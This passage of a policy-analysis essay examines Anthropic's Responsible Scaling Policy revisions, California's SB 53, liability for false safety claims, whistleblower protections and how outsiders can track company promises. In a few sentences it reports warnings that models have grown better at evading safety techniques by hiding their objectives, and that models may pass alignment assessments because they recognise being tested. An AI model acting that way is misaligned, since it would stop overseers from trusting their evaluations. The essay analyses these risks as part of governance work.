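Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also assessed version 3.0 as if it were a new document and still found little in it that would stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Much of it depends on Anthropic making a "strong argument" for safety, which Anthropic itself judges. He worried that a company with no commitment to pause would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

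He also objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and he wouldn't call anything in it a commitment unless changing it required a slower and clearer procedure. Board approval is a procedure, but it isn't necessarily slow. Neither the RSP nor SB 53 requires a notice period, though one of, say, 60 days would at least give employees and outsiders time to object before a developer dropped a promise.

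GovAI's researchers also reacted negatively at first but became more positive on a closer reading. They accept that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest, weaker policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

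A footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. So the commitment had always been conditional, although GovAI faults Anthropic for letting people believe otherwise.

The clause is good evidence that Anthropic's promise was not absolute, but it is a weaker reason for deleting the promise. Anthropic could use the clause only under stated conditions, and it had said it would then invest significantly in making the case for government action. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Because it rewrote the policy in advance, it never had to show that the conditions for the exception were met.

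GovAI considered whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment and invoked the clause when necessary. It objected that this would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the risks rivals already posed, even when they added a lot. Version 3.0 permits the same argument, so the temptation remains, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on that argument.

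Anthropic's reasons are least convincing as a response to the criticism that it could have promised more on its own. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would cost much or depend on what competitors do, so the problem of acting alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

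Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

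The old commitment covered training as well as deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, though the company hopes to formalise them over time. The delay is decent evidence against the fear that Anthropic would no longer consider holding anything back. It doesn't answer the critics' point about commitments, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can change it.

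### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

| Version | In effect from | What changed | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the automated R&D threshold; changed how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
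| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules for analysing individual models between Risk Reports | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the automated R&D threshold; limited who must receive unredacted Risk Reports; let reports describe the position up to 30 days earlier; required disclosure of redactions; allowed several reviewers to split a report | Mixed |

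The automated R&D threshold, which determines whether a model is "highly capable", changed the most. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that pace with the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also added an alternative test of whether models could replace all of the company's researchers.

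By version 3.4, Anthropic had added the comparison with its fastest past progress. Further acceleration also had to seem likely, whereas under version 3.1 it was enough that it "could" follow. Anthropic explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable, but the two edits made it harder for faster progress to trigger the company's strictest commitments.

The weapons threshold now covers less severe damage but requires more capability from the model. Version 3.0 concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, whereas the current text includes damage comparable to it. Under Version 3.0, it was enough for the model to significantly help a team that already had expert support. The model must now be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Whether a given model crosses the new threshold sooner than the old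 one depends on which is harder for it to meet.

Some changes improved oversight. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when choosing outside reviewers, but since April it has needed the Trust's approval. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Other staff still receive a lightly redacted version.

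Anthropic explained these revisions in the changelog, on the policy page, and in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) on what changed in the RSP since the previous report.

The goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap can change more easily, because the RSP doesn't require the board to approve new ones. Anthropic must instead discuss any changes in its next Risk Report. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One of these goals was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and took it off the Roadmap 13 days later.

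### If the RSP had been the legal framework

If Anthropic had used the RSP to comply with SB 53 instead of writing the FCF, version 2.2 of the RSP would have been legally binding for 54 days, from 1 January 2026 until version 3.0 replaced it. Anthropic could still have made the same change without anyone's permission, because SB 53 never required a commitment to pause.

The duty to disclose would have made almost no difference. Dropping the commitment would have counted as a material change on any reasonable reading, so Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. It published the new policy and a long explanation on 24 February, the day the change took effect.

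SB 53 wouldn't have made the changes in version 3.0 easier to trace either. It requires a justification but no redline or list of changes, so Anthropic would have met its requirements. Anthropic's policy page links to redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for version 3.0. Version 3.0 is the largest revision in the policy's history, but its changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to the explanation. The entry for version 2.0 describes about ten changes in detail.

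The duty to comply would have mattered more. A company that breaks a voluntary policy can explain itself afterwards or change the policy to fit what it did. If the same text is its legal framework, the company must change the text before acting, because a later amendment doesn't undo the breach.

This could have mattered for Claude Opus 4.6. If the Attorney General had believed that the model could do an entry-level researcher's work, the missing affirmative case would have been a possible violation. Anthropic could have replied that the policy left the determination to the company, and that its sabotage report contained much of the same material. It could also have questioned whether the act applied to the model. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke version 2.2 of the policy. But the Attorney General could have demanded a better answer than "increasingly difficult", and Anthropic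 could not have ended the inquiry by rewriting the policy on 24 February.

Even if the framework had been legally binding, the pause would not have been an absolute promise. Version 2.2 included the escape clause, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards under that clause and still complied.

SB 53 would also have limited what Anthropic could cut from a single framework. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks. If the RSP had been the only framework, the Attorney General could have argued that version 3.0 no longer covered everything the act requires. Because the FCF already addressed these subjects, Anthropic was free to narrow the RSP.

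The FCF does not seem to have contained a commitment to pause. Anthropic did not mention one when it described the framework in December 2025 and July 2026, though summaries can leave things out. Anthropic revised the FCF in March 2026, a few weeks after revising the RSP, but that revision was about the capability tiers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from the FCF as well as the RSP. If the FCF never contained one, the 30-day rule did not apply to the most criticised change to Anthropic's safety commitments.

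Legal force might also have made Anthropic drop the commitment sooner. Before 1 January 2026, it could have rewritten the RSP with no legal duty to follow it or explain the change, and its lawyers would have had good reason to suggest doing so. Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic calls its Roadmap goals non-binding to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. That explanation would fit Anthropic better if its RSP were also its SB 53 framework, but the two are separate documents. Anthropic says it borrowed the idea of public but non-binding goals from the transparency rules it had proposed to legislators.

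## When the law reaches the voluntary policy

Anthropic did not break SB 53 when it dropped a commitment from the RSP in February 2026. It could also break a promise that is still in the RSP without violating the act's duty to comply, which covers only its frontier AI framework. But if Anthropic then told the public it had kept the promise, that statement could be illegal. Revising the policy afterwards wouldn't make the statement true. If a company skips a test that its policy requires, announces in March that it followed the policy, and deletes the requirement in April, the March statement was still false when the company made it.

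A promise such as "We will test every model" would be deceptive if the company never meant to run the tests, but not just because it later skips one. That intent is hard to prove. A statement such as "We tested this model" is true or false when the company publishes it, and company records should show which. Most of the legal risk from a voluntary policy therefore comes from the system cards and other documents in which a company reports what it did.

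### The two bans in SB 53

California's act bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their "management of catastrophic risk". It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about how they have implemented or complied with their frontier AI frameworks.

The first ban applies to developers of any size, although only large ones face the act's civil penalty. A blog post, an interview or a letter to an official could break it, because it isn't limited to particular documents. It can also cover claims about a voluntary policy, because following such a policy is one way to manage catastrophic risk. In the first sentence of the RSP, Anthropic calls it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", which is very close to the wording of the ban. Anthropic could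 reply that the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from the act. That reply might work for some of the policy but would be weak for biological weapons, which are central to both the policy and the act.

The two definitions of catastrophic risk could also make an honest statement misleading. If Anthropic called catastrophic risk low in a Risk Report, a reader who knew only California's definition might misunderstand, so it would be safer for Anthropic to repeat the RSP's definition in the report.

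The second ban covers procedural claims that the first might miss, but not claims that are only about the voluntary policy. For example, if OpenAI falsely claimed to have presented a material update of the FGF to both boards, that would be a statement about compliance with the framework, even if OpenAI could argue that the statement had little to do with catastrophic risk.

Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who says that the tests are finished, and sincerely believes it but never asked anyone, has acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. The act doesn't specify who has to prove this, though California courts usually place the burden on the party claiming an exception. The act doesn't define "materially" either. In other areas of law, courts ask whether a reasonable person would consider the statement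 important. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and a claim that it had finished on time would have been false but probably not material.

### A false claim in a system card

Suppose a developer's voluntary policy requires outside testers to attack the final version of a model's safeguards against biological weapons before release. The testers attack an early version. The developer then changes the safeguards and releases the model without another test. The system card states that the model "met every requirement of our safety policy".

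The statement is false and concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. It is probably material, because customers and officials would want to know that nobody outside the company had tested the safeguards in use. Under the first ban, the argument would mostly be about the defence, and the outcome would depend on what the company knew:

- If an internal record wrongly showed the test as complete, and the card's author had checked that record, the company would have a good defence.
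- If the policy required only a test of "the safeguards", and the company thought that an early version was enough, the defence would depend on how natural that reading was. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how far apart such readings can be.
- If a safety researcher had warned managers before the release that the final version was untested, the company would struggle to show good faith.

A vague policy therefore protects a company here too, since it is harder to prove that a claim to have followed it was false.

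The second ban could apply if the compliance framework contained the same requirement and the developer claimed compliance with both documents in the card, but it would not apply if the framework didn't require the test and the card included no claim about the framework. Anthropic made a claim about both documents in its June 2026 system card. There is no public evidence that the claim was false, but if the tests had departed materially from both documents, that one sentence could have violated both bans.

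SB 53 also lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a system card. The report must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. If the card mixes results for the framework and the voluntary policy, the Attorney General can more easily argue that readers would take a claim about one to cover the other.

A cautious company could list the tests it ran and make no general claim of compliance. That would reduce its legal risk, but readers would have to compare the list with the policy themselves.

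Other laws would treat the same false claim differently:

| Law | Who can sue | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Main difficulty for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's two bans | California's Attorney General, for the civil penalty | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Showing what the company knew; for the second ban, linking the claim to the compliance framework |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No | Showing that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices |
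| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General, district attorneys and some other public lawyers; customers who lost money or property | Generally no | Showing that a system card counts as commercial speech |
| Rule 10b-5, under federal securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors who lost money | Yes, unless the company was reckless | Proving knowledge or recklessness |
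| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Investors who bought the registered shares | Generally no, for the company selling the shares | Finding the false claim in the registration statement itself |

### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including deceptive statements that a company had no duty to make. Privacy policies are the closest precedent. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, even when no law required the promise. Facebook settled such a case in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a developer that misreported its safety tests would more likely face an order, with penalties if it later broke that order.

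The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. This would be easier if hospitals or banks had chosen the model partly for its safety record than if its only customers had never heard of a system card.

A false safety claim could cost the company much more under California's Unfair Competition Law than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The Unfair Competition Law's maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each deceptive communication separately, and the claim might appear in thousands of sales messages. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and the state's false advertising law over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. It would be harder to count one sentence in a system card on one web page as many violations.

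A developer might argue that a system card is more like a scientific paper than an advertisement. That argument is fairly strong for a table of test results, but weaker for a sentence assuring customers that the model met the company's safety policy. The California Supreme Court took a broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It held that consumer protection law could apply to Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, including statements in letters to newspapers and universities. No court has decided how that ruling applies to test results or safety assurances in a system card.

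It is also undecided whether customers could use the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to enforce SB 53. The UCL bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute. SB 53 reserves its civil penalty for the Attorney General, but a customer who had lost money might seek a refund or a court order instead. The company would reply that legislators meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General.

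If Congress overrode SB 53, federal consumer and securities laws would still apply to false claims about safety. Whether California's consumer law also applied would depend on how Congress worded the override.

### Statements to investors

Rule 10b-5 prohibits companies from deceiving investors about important facts, and it covers private share sales as well as trading on a stock exchange. In a 1998 case against the drug maker Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that technical advertisements in medical journals could support a securities claim if market professionals used them to value the company's shares. Investors in an AI developer could make a similar argument about a system card.

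They would find it harder to sue over the voluntary policy itself. In 2017 another federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by publishing a code of ethics that its chief executive then broke, because it considered the code aspirational. A developer could describe much of its safety policy in the same way, especially goals that it calls non-binding. But the false claim in the invented system card is a statement about what the company had already done for a particular model, not an aspiration.

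This became more important for Anthropic when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, was preliminary, and the company could still change it. Once a registration statement takes effect, investors who buy the registered shares can sue under Section 11 if it contained a material falsehood at that time, without having to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

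A system card is not normally part of a registration statement, so a false claim that appeared only in the card wouldn't support a Section 11 case. If the company repeated the claim in its final prospectus, it could be liable even if the mistake was honest and reasonable, although SB 53 would excuse such a mistake. Lawyers therefore have good reason to check a claim about following a safety policy more carefully in a prospectus than in a blog post.

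Anthropic's own filing would also make it difficult for the company to argue that a missed safety test wasn't important to investors. On the opening pages, Anthropic describes its structure as consistent with its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders could therefore bear much of the cost.

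Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could also undermine that work.

These warnings would help Anthropic against an investor who accused it of hiding the general danger. They would help much less if the company had misreported its own conduct, because an investor who knows that alignment tests can be unreliable still wouldn't know that the company had skipped one.

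### When one document refers to the other

OpenAI writes in the FGF that the PF and FGF "together describe OpenAI's practices", and later refers readers to Appendix B of the PF for "additional detail about our deployment governance". These passages could matter a lot if they make some of the PF part of the framework that OpenAI must follow.

Under Appendix B, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about releases, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. If the appendix were binding, releasing a model without the group's review could violate state law.

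The case for including the appendix starts with the topics SB 53 requires a framework to cover, including internal governance and reviews before a release. OpenAI's short governance section in the FGF names the two companies responsible for compliance, mentions legal and compliance reviews, and refers readers to the appendix. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI relied on the appendix to complete a description the law requires, so it can't treat the same text as voluntary when someone tries to enforce it.

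Contract law offers some support. In *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), an inventor had signed an agreement that directed him to the university's patent policy. A California appeals court held that the policy was part of the contract and that the university couldn't reduce his share of the royalties by changing the policy later. The court didn't require the agreement to say expressly that it incorporated the policy.

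But a safety framework isn't a contract, and OpenAI has good arguments on the other side. It wrote that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" and didn't include the PF in that statement. It described the PF as its own approach, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. The phrase "additional detail" also suggests that the FGF is complete without the appendix. If the appendix were part of the framework, SB 53's 30-day rule would apply to material changes in it, even though OpenAI set up a separate procedure for changing the PF. Companies might also stop referring readers to useful information if each reference created a new legal duty.

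The argument for making the whole PF binding is weaker. It would rest on the words "together describe" and would erase the distinction OpenAI draws between the two documents in the same sentence. No court has decided the question, but a court would be more likely to enforce Appendix B than the entire PF, and it might well enforce neither.

The words "together describe" could still create liability under the first ban on false statements. They are a factual claim about how OpenAI manages severe risks, and they appear in a document that the law requires. If OpenAI routinely ignored the PF, the claim could be misleading even if the PF itself had no legal force. A single missed step probably wouldn't be enough.

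Anthropic separates its documents more clearly, stating in the RSP that separate compliance frameworks address laws such as SB 53. It adds that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements", which leaves a little room for argument. Anthropic's Transparency Hub also lists the RSP and the FCF under one heading on a page about its "voluntary commitments". That label could confuse a reader who wants to know which promises the law enforces, but it doesn't make the FCF voluntary, because SB 53 determines the FCF's legal status.

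The RSP could also affect how a court interprets the FCF. When Anthropic announced the FCF, it wrote that much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years, and it named the RSP as the policy that had outlined its approach since 2023. In July 2026, it revised one of the FCF's tiers to match the RSP. If a term in that tier were unclear, a court might consult the RSP to learn what Anthropic meant, and the RSP would then help define a legal duty without becoming binding itself.

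### Employees who report a breach

Outsiders will rarely know that a company skipped a test, so enforcement may depend on an employee reporting it. While SB 53 was still a bill, Anthropic endorsed its protections for whistleblowers who report violations of the act or "specific and substantial dangers" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. A breach of the RSP that doesn't violate the act would qualify only if it created such a danger. Anthropic has its own procedure for reporting RSP breaches.

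| | SB 53 | Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
| Who gets protection | Employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anthropic staff |
| Who can receive the report | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | More than one option, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
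| Follow-up | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel and give the employee monthly updates | Anthropic promises a prompt investigation, a written record and quarterly updates to the board |
| If the company retaliates | The employee can sue | Anthropic promises to protect the employee, but the RSP names no outside enforcer |

Suppose an employee who works on risk assessment discovers the untested safeguards from the earlier example, and only the RSP requires the test. The employee can use Anthropic's internal channel. SB 53 would protect a report to the Attorney General only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial. Untested safeguards against biological weapons on a powerful public model might qualify, but a Risk Report published a week late almost certainly wouldn't.

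If Anthropic publishes a system card claiming that the model met the RSP, an employee who thinks the claim is false can report it as a suspected violation of SB 53. The law can then protect a report that previously only the company's promise protected. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but doesn't have to be right.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on these risks, so it would not cover a salesperson who noticed the same false claim. California's general whistleblower law might, because it protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to certain people inside the company. Federal law also protects employees who report suspected securities violations to the SEC.

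Anthropic's procedure is broader in some ways. It is open to all staff and covers any breach of the RSP, however small. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches, which could be awkward, but a report about that officer can go to a board member.

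The main weakness is that Anthropic controls the procedure and its results. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. It can also change the procedure whenever it revises the RSP. An employee who suffered retaliation could argue that the promise of protection was part of the terms of employment. California courts sometimes enforce company policies on that basis, but they let employers change them after reasonable notice.

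### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies made further promises in an accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

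Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

SB 53 requires a company to keep these promises only if it also writes them into its frontier AI framework. A company that admitted missing the deadline for hiring an auditor would have broken the accord but probably no law. If it announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk when the audit hadn't started, the Attorney General could sue under the first ban on false statements.

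## How outsiders can follow both documents

A false claim about safety tests has legal consequences only if someone notices it. Employees are best placed to notice, but outsiders can catch some discrepancies by comparing a company's promises with the records it produces later. The law requires companies to publish a report on each model they release, but almost nothing about models that only their staff use. For those internal models, Anthropic's voluntary policy is a better public source than its compliance framework.

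### Records required by law

The main public record under SB 53 is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet the requirements of its framework.

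The item on outside evaluators in transparency reports partly makes up for vague frameworks. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. If it used outside evaluators for four models and none for the fifth, it wouldn't break that promise, but anyone who read all five transparency reports could see the change.

The act requires only summaries and sets no minimum level of detail. A company that puts its transparency report inside a system card doesn't have to mark which passages the law required, so readers may struggle to separate them from voluntary material.

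A developer doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The act exempts these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain either through a public records request. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, but it doesn't have to do the same for the summaries of internal risk.

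Records requests won't recover redacted passages of a published framework, because the company keeps the unredacted text and doesn't have to file a copy with the state.

In Europe, a signatory to the Code of Practice gives the AI Office its unpublished framework and a model report. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and describes its evaluations and safeguards. The company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information.

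| Record | Origin | Who can read it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Anyone, apart from redactions | With each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary of internal-use risk | SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services; exempt from records requests | Every three months or on another agreed schedule |
| Incident report | SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services; exempt from records requests | Usually within 15 days |
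| Model report | EU Code | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | By the time of release in the EU, with later updates |
| Risk Report | RSP | Anyone, apart from redactions | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | RSP | Anyone, apart from redactions | Continuously, with updates as goals change |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | RSP | Usually anyone, but a review that the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests may be private | Only in some cases |
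| Check of Anthropic's procedures | RSP | Anthropic doesn't promise to publish it | About once a year |

### Risk Reports as evidence

Anthropic's Risk Reports address some of the topics that SB 53 keeps confidential. The August 2026 report has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and its analysis of misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use and the limits of that monitoring.

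The report is also useful because Anthropic sets out its reasoning in numbered claims that a reader can challenge one at a time. For example, it claims that severe misalignment that is present across a model's behaviour, and that nobody has detected, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely";
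- experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely";
- it is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it;
- it is "unlikely" given the results of the alignment assessment.

The report states its conclusion more confidently than any of the four. This may be justified, because several moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but they add up to much less if one flaw affects them all. For example, this model and earlier ones may have behaved well in their assessments because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. An outsider can therefore find the weakest part of the argument without inside information, but may need the redacted evidence to judge how weak it is.

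The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors, but it shouldn't count as independent, because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

Risk Reports become more useful as they accumulate, because Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described earlier and review decisions to use significant new models internally between reports. A reader can check whether each safeguard described in one report appears in the next, and ask about any that has disappeared without explanation.

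Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many will be "very high-level".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) doesn't require a similar periodic report. OpenAI publishes its PF findings mainly in the system cards that accompany releases. The public learned about Astra's dangerous cyber capabilities before its release because OpenAI chose to announce them. GovAI hopes other companies will adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, which would make it easier to compare how they handle internal models.

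#### Checking a Roadmap goal

The Roadmap's archive lets readers compare a goal's original wording with the evidence Anthropic later gave for meeting it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of matching the outsiders who look for jailbreaks in its bug bounty programme. At that point the goal concerned classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting it by 1 January 2027.

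When Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded, it described a comparison between its automated system and bug bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September and targeted its biological weapons classifiers. A careful reader would ask whether Anthropic had tested its chemical weapons classifiers as thoroughly.

The RSP's wording also implies a slightly higher goal than the Roadmap's. In the RSP's table, Anthropic plans for its internal testers to perform "better" than the bug bounty participants, while in the Roadmap it was enough to match them. The Roadmap is the better text to check against, because a footnote in the RSP describes that column of the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere.

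### Finding the right version

The RSP is easy to follow. Anthropic promises only to keep the current version on its website, but in May 2026 its policy page also linked to every earlier version, back to September 2023. The page included dated notes on what had changed and redlines for the most recent updates.

The Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) was much harder to use when it first appeared. Anthropic put it on a separate portal for compliance documents, which displayed the pages in a form that readers couldn't easily download or copy. The portal loaded an ordinary PDF in the background, but finding it took some technical skill. This was an odd way to publish a document that the law requires to be conspicuous, and it made searching the text or comparing two versions harder.

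SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep superseded frameworks online, but outsiders can still reconstruct some of the history. Zhu's study traced four versions of the FCF and reproduced Anthropic's changelog. OpenAI promises a changelog for the FGF. But a changelog is less useful than the old text, because the company chooses what to mention and how to describe it.

A reader who starts with the RSP may not learn the other document's name. Anthropic refers to "separate compliance frameworks" in version 3.4 but doesn't name the FCF. It did name the FCF in its explanation of version 3.0, as one of the public documents it uses to meet legal requirements.

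METR keeps an index of published company policies to make them easier to compare and criticize. Its list for Anthropic contains all nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 to 3.4, but not the FCF. Someone who relied on it could follow the voluntary policy closely and miss the document that SB 53 makes enforceable.

Some relevant texts are not part of either document. Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting breaches of the RSP. It revised this policy internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. The revision gave employees more ways to report a breach and let them ask informally about possible violations. In November, Amodei devoted a section of an essay to voluntary actions Anthropic had taken, and according to Eadicicco he used the essay to announce the pause in general releases. A complete record of Anthropic's promises would have to include statements like these, which don't appear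 in either framework's changelog.

### Following one promise

Outsiders can follow the documents most reliably by tracing a single promise through all of them. The example below uses Anthropic's promise about which employees receive an unredacted Risk Report.

| Step | What to do | Result for this promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find it in the voluntary policy | Copy the exact words and note the section | RSP 3.4, governance section: unredacted reports go to "at least 200" employees |
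| 2. Look for it in the compliance framework | Search for the subject as well as the wording | Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF mention no such promise; the FCF's own text on internal governance is the place to confirm this |
| 3. Label it | Use "binding", "voluntary" or "both", and give the reason | Voluntary, unless the FCF repeats it; SB 53 doesn't require it |
| 4. Archive the versions | Save the files themselves, with their dates and web addresses | RSP 3.4 of 8 July 2026 with its redline, and FCF version 2 of 24 July |
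| 5. Match it to later evidence | Check the latest system card, then any other record that covers the subject | System cards describe models, so the August 2026 Risk Report is more relevant; it has sections on redactions and on governance changes |
| 6. Log changes | Record the old wording, the new wording and the company's reason | Before July, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted report; Anthropic cited sensitive information and the company's growth |

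Checking the compliance framework once a month would be sensible, because a company has 30 days to publish a material change to it. Readers who want to know which version of the RSP applied to a particular release need to check it on the day of each update.

Another part of the RSP relies on the promise edited in July, though the edit looks minor on its own. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report on a highly capable model if the report is too heavily redacted. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether it is. Anthropic points out that the many employees with the unredacted text will be able to object if they disagree.

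The edit reduced the number of people guaranteed to be in that position. The earlier promise grew with the company, but the new minimum is fixed at 200 employees, which is 10% of the staff at a company of 2,000 and 4% at a company of 5,000. This weakens an informal check on redactions, although it would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet about a badly misleading report.

An outsider can't tell from the log whether Anthropic kept the promise, because there is no public list of who received the August report. The accurate entry is "no public evidence either way". The yearly check of Anthropic's procedures could cover this, but Anthropic hasn't promised to publish the results. An employee who should have received the report and didn't could use the internal reporting channel.

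A promise that appears in both documents needs a separate entry for each. For 16 days in July, the RSP's revised threshold for automated research and development didn't match the corresponding FCF tier, so a reader who saved only one document would have had the wrong definition for the other. The entries also need different labels, because the FCF tier is part of a framework that Anthropic is legally required to follow, while the outside review that the RSP attaches to the same threshold is voluntary.

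A promise about a safeguard is easier to check against a system card. If a company promised to keep a classifier on every public model, the card should describe the classifier and report how well it worked. Readers can then compare the card with the previous model's and look for missing tests, lower scores or softer wording.

### What the independent scores measure

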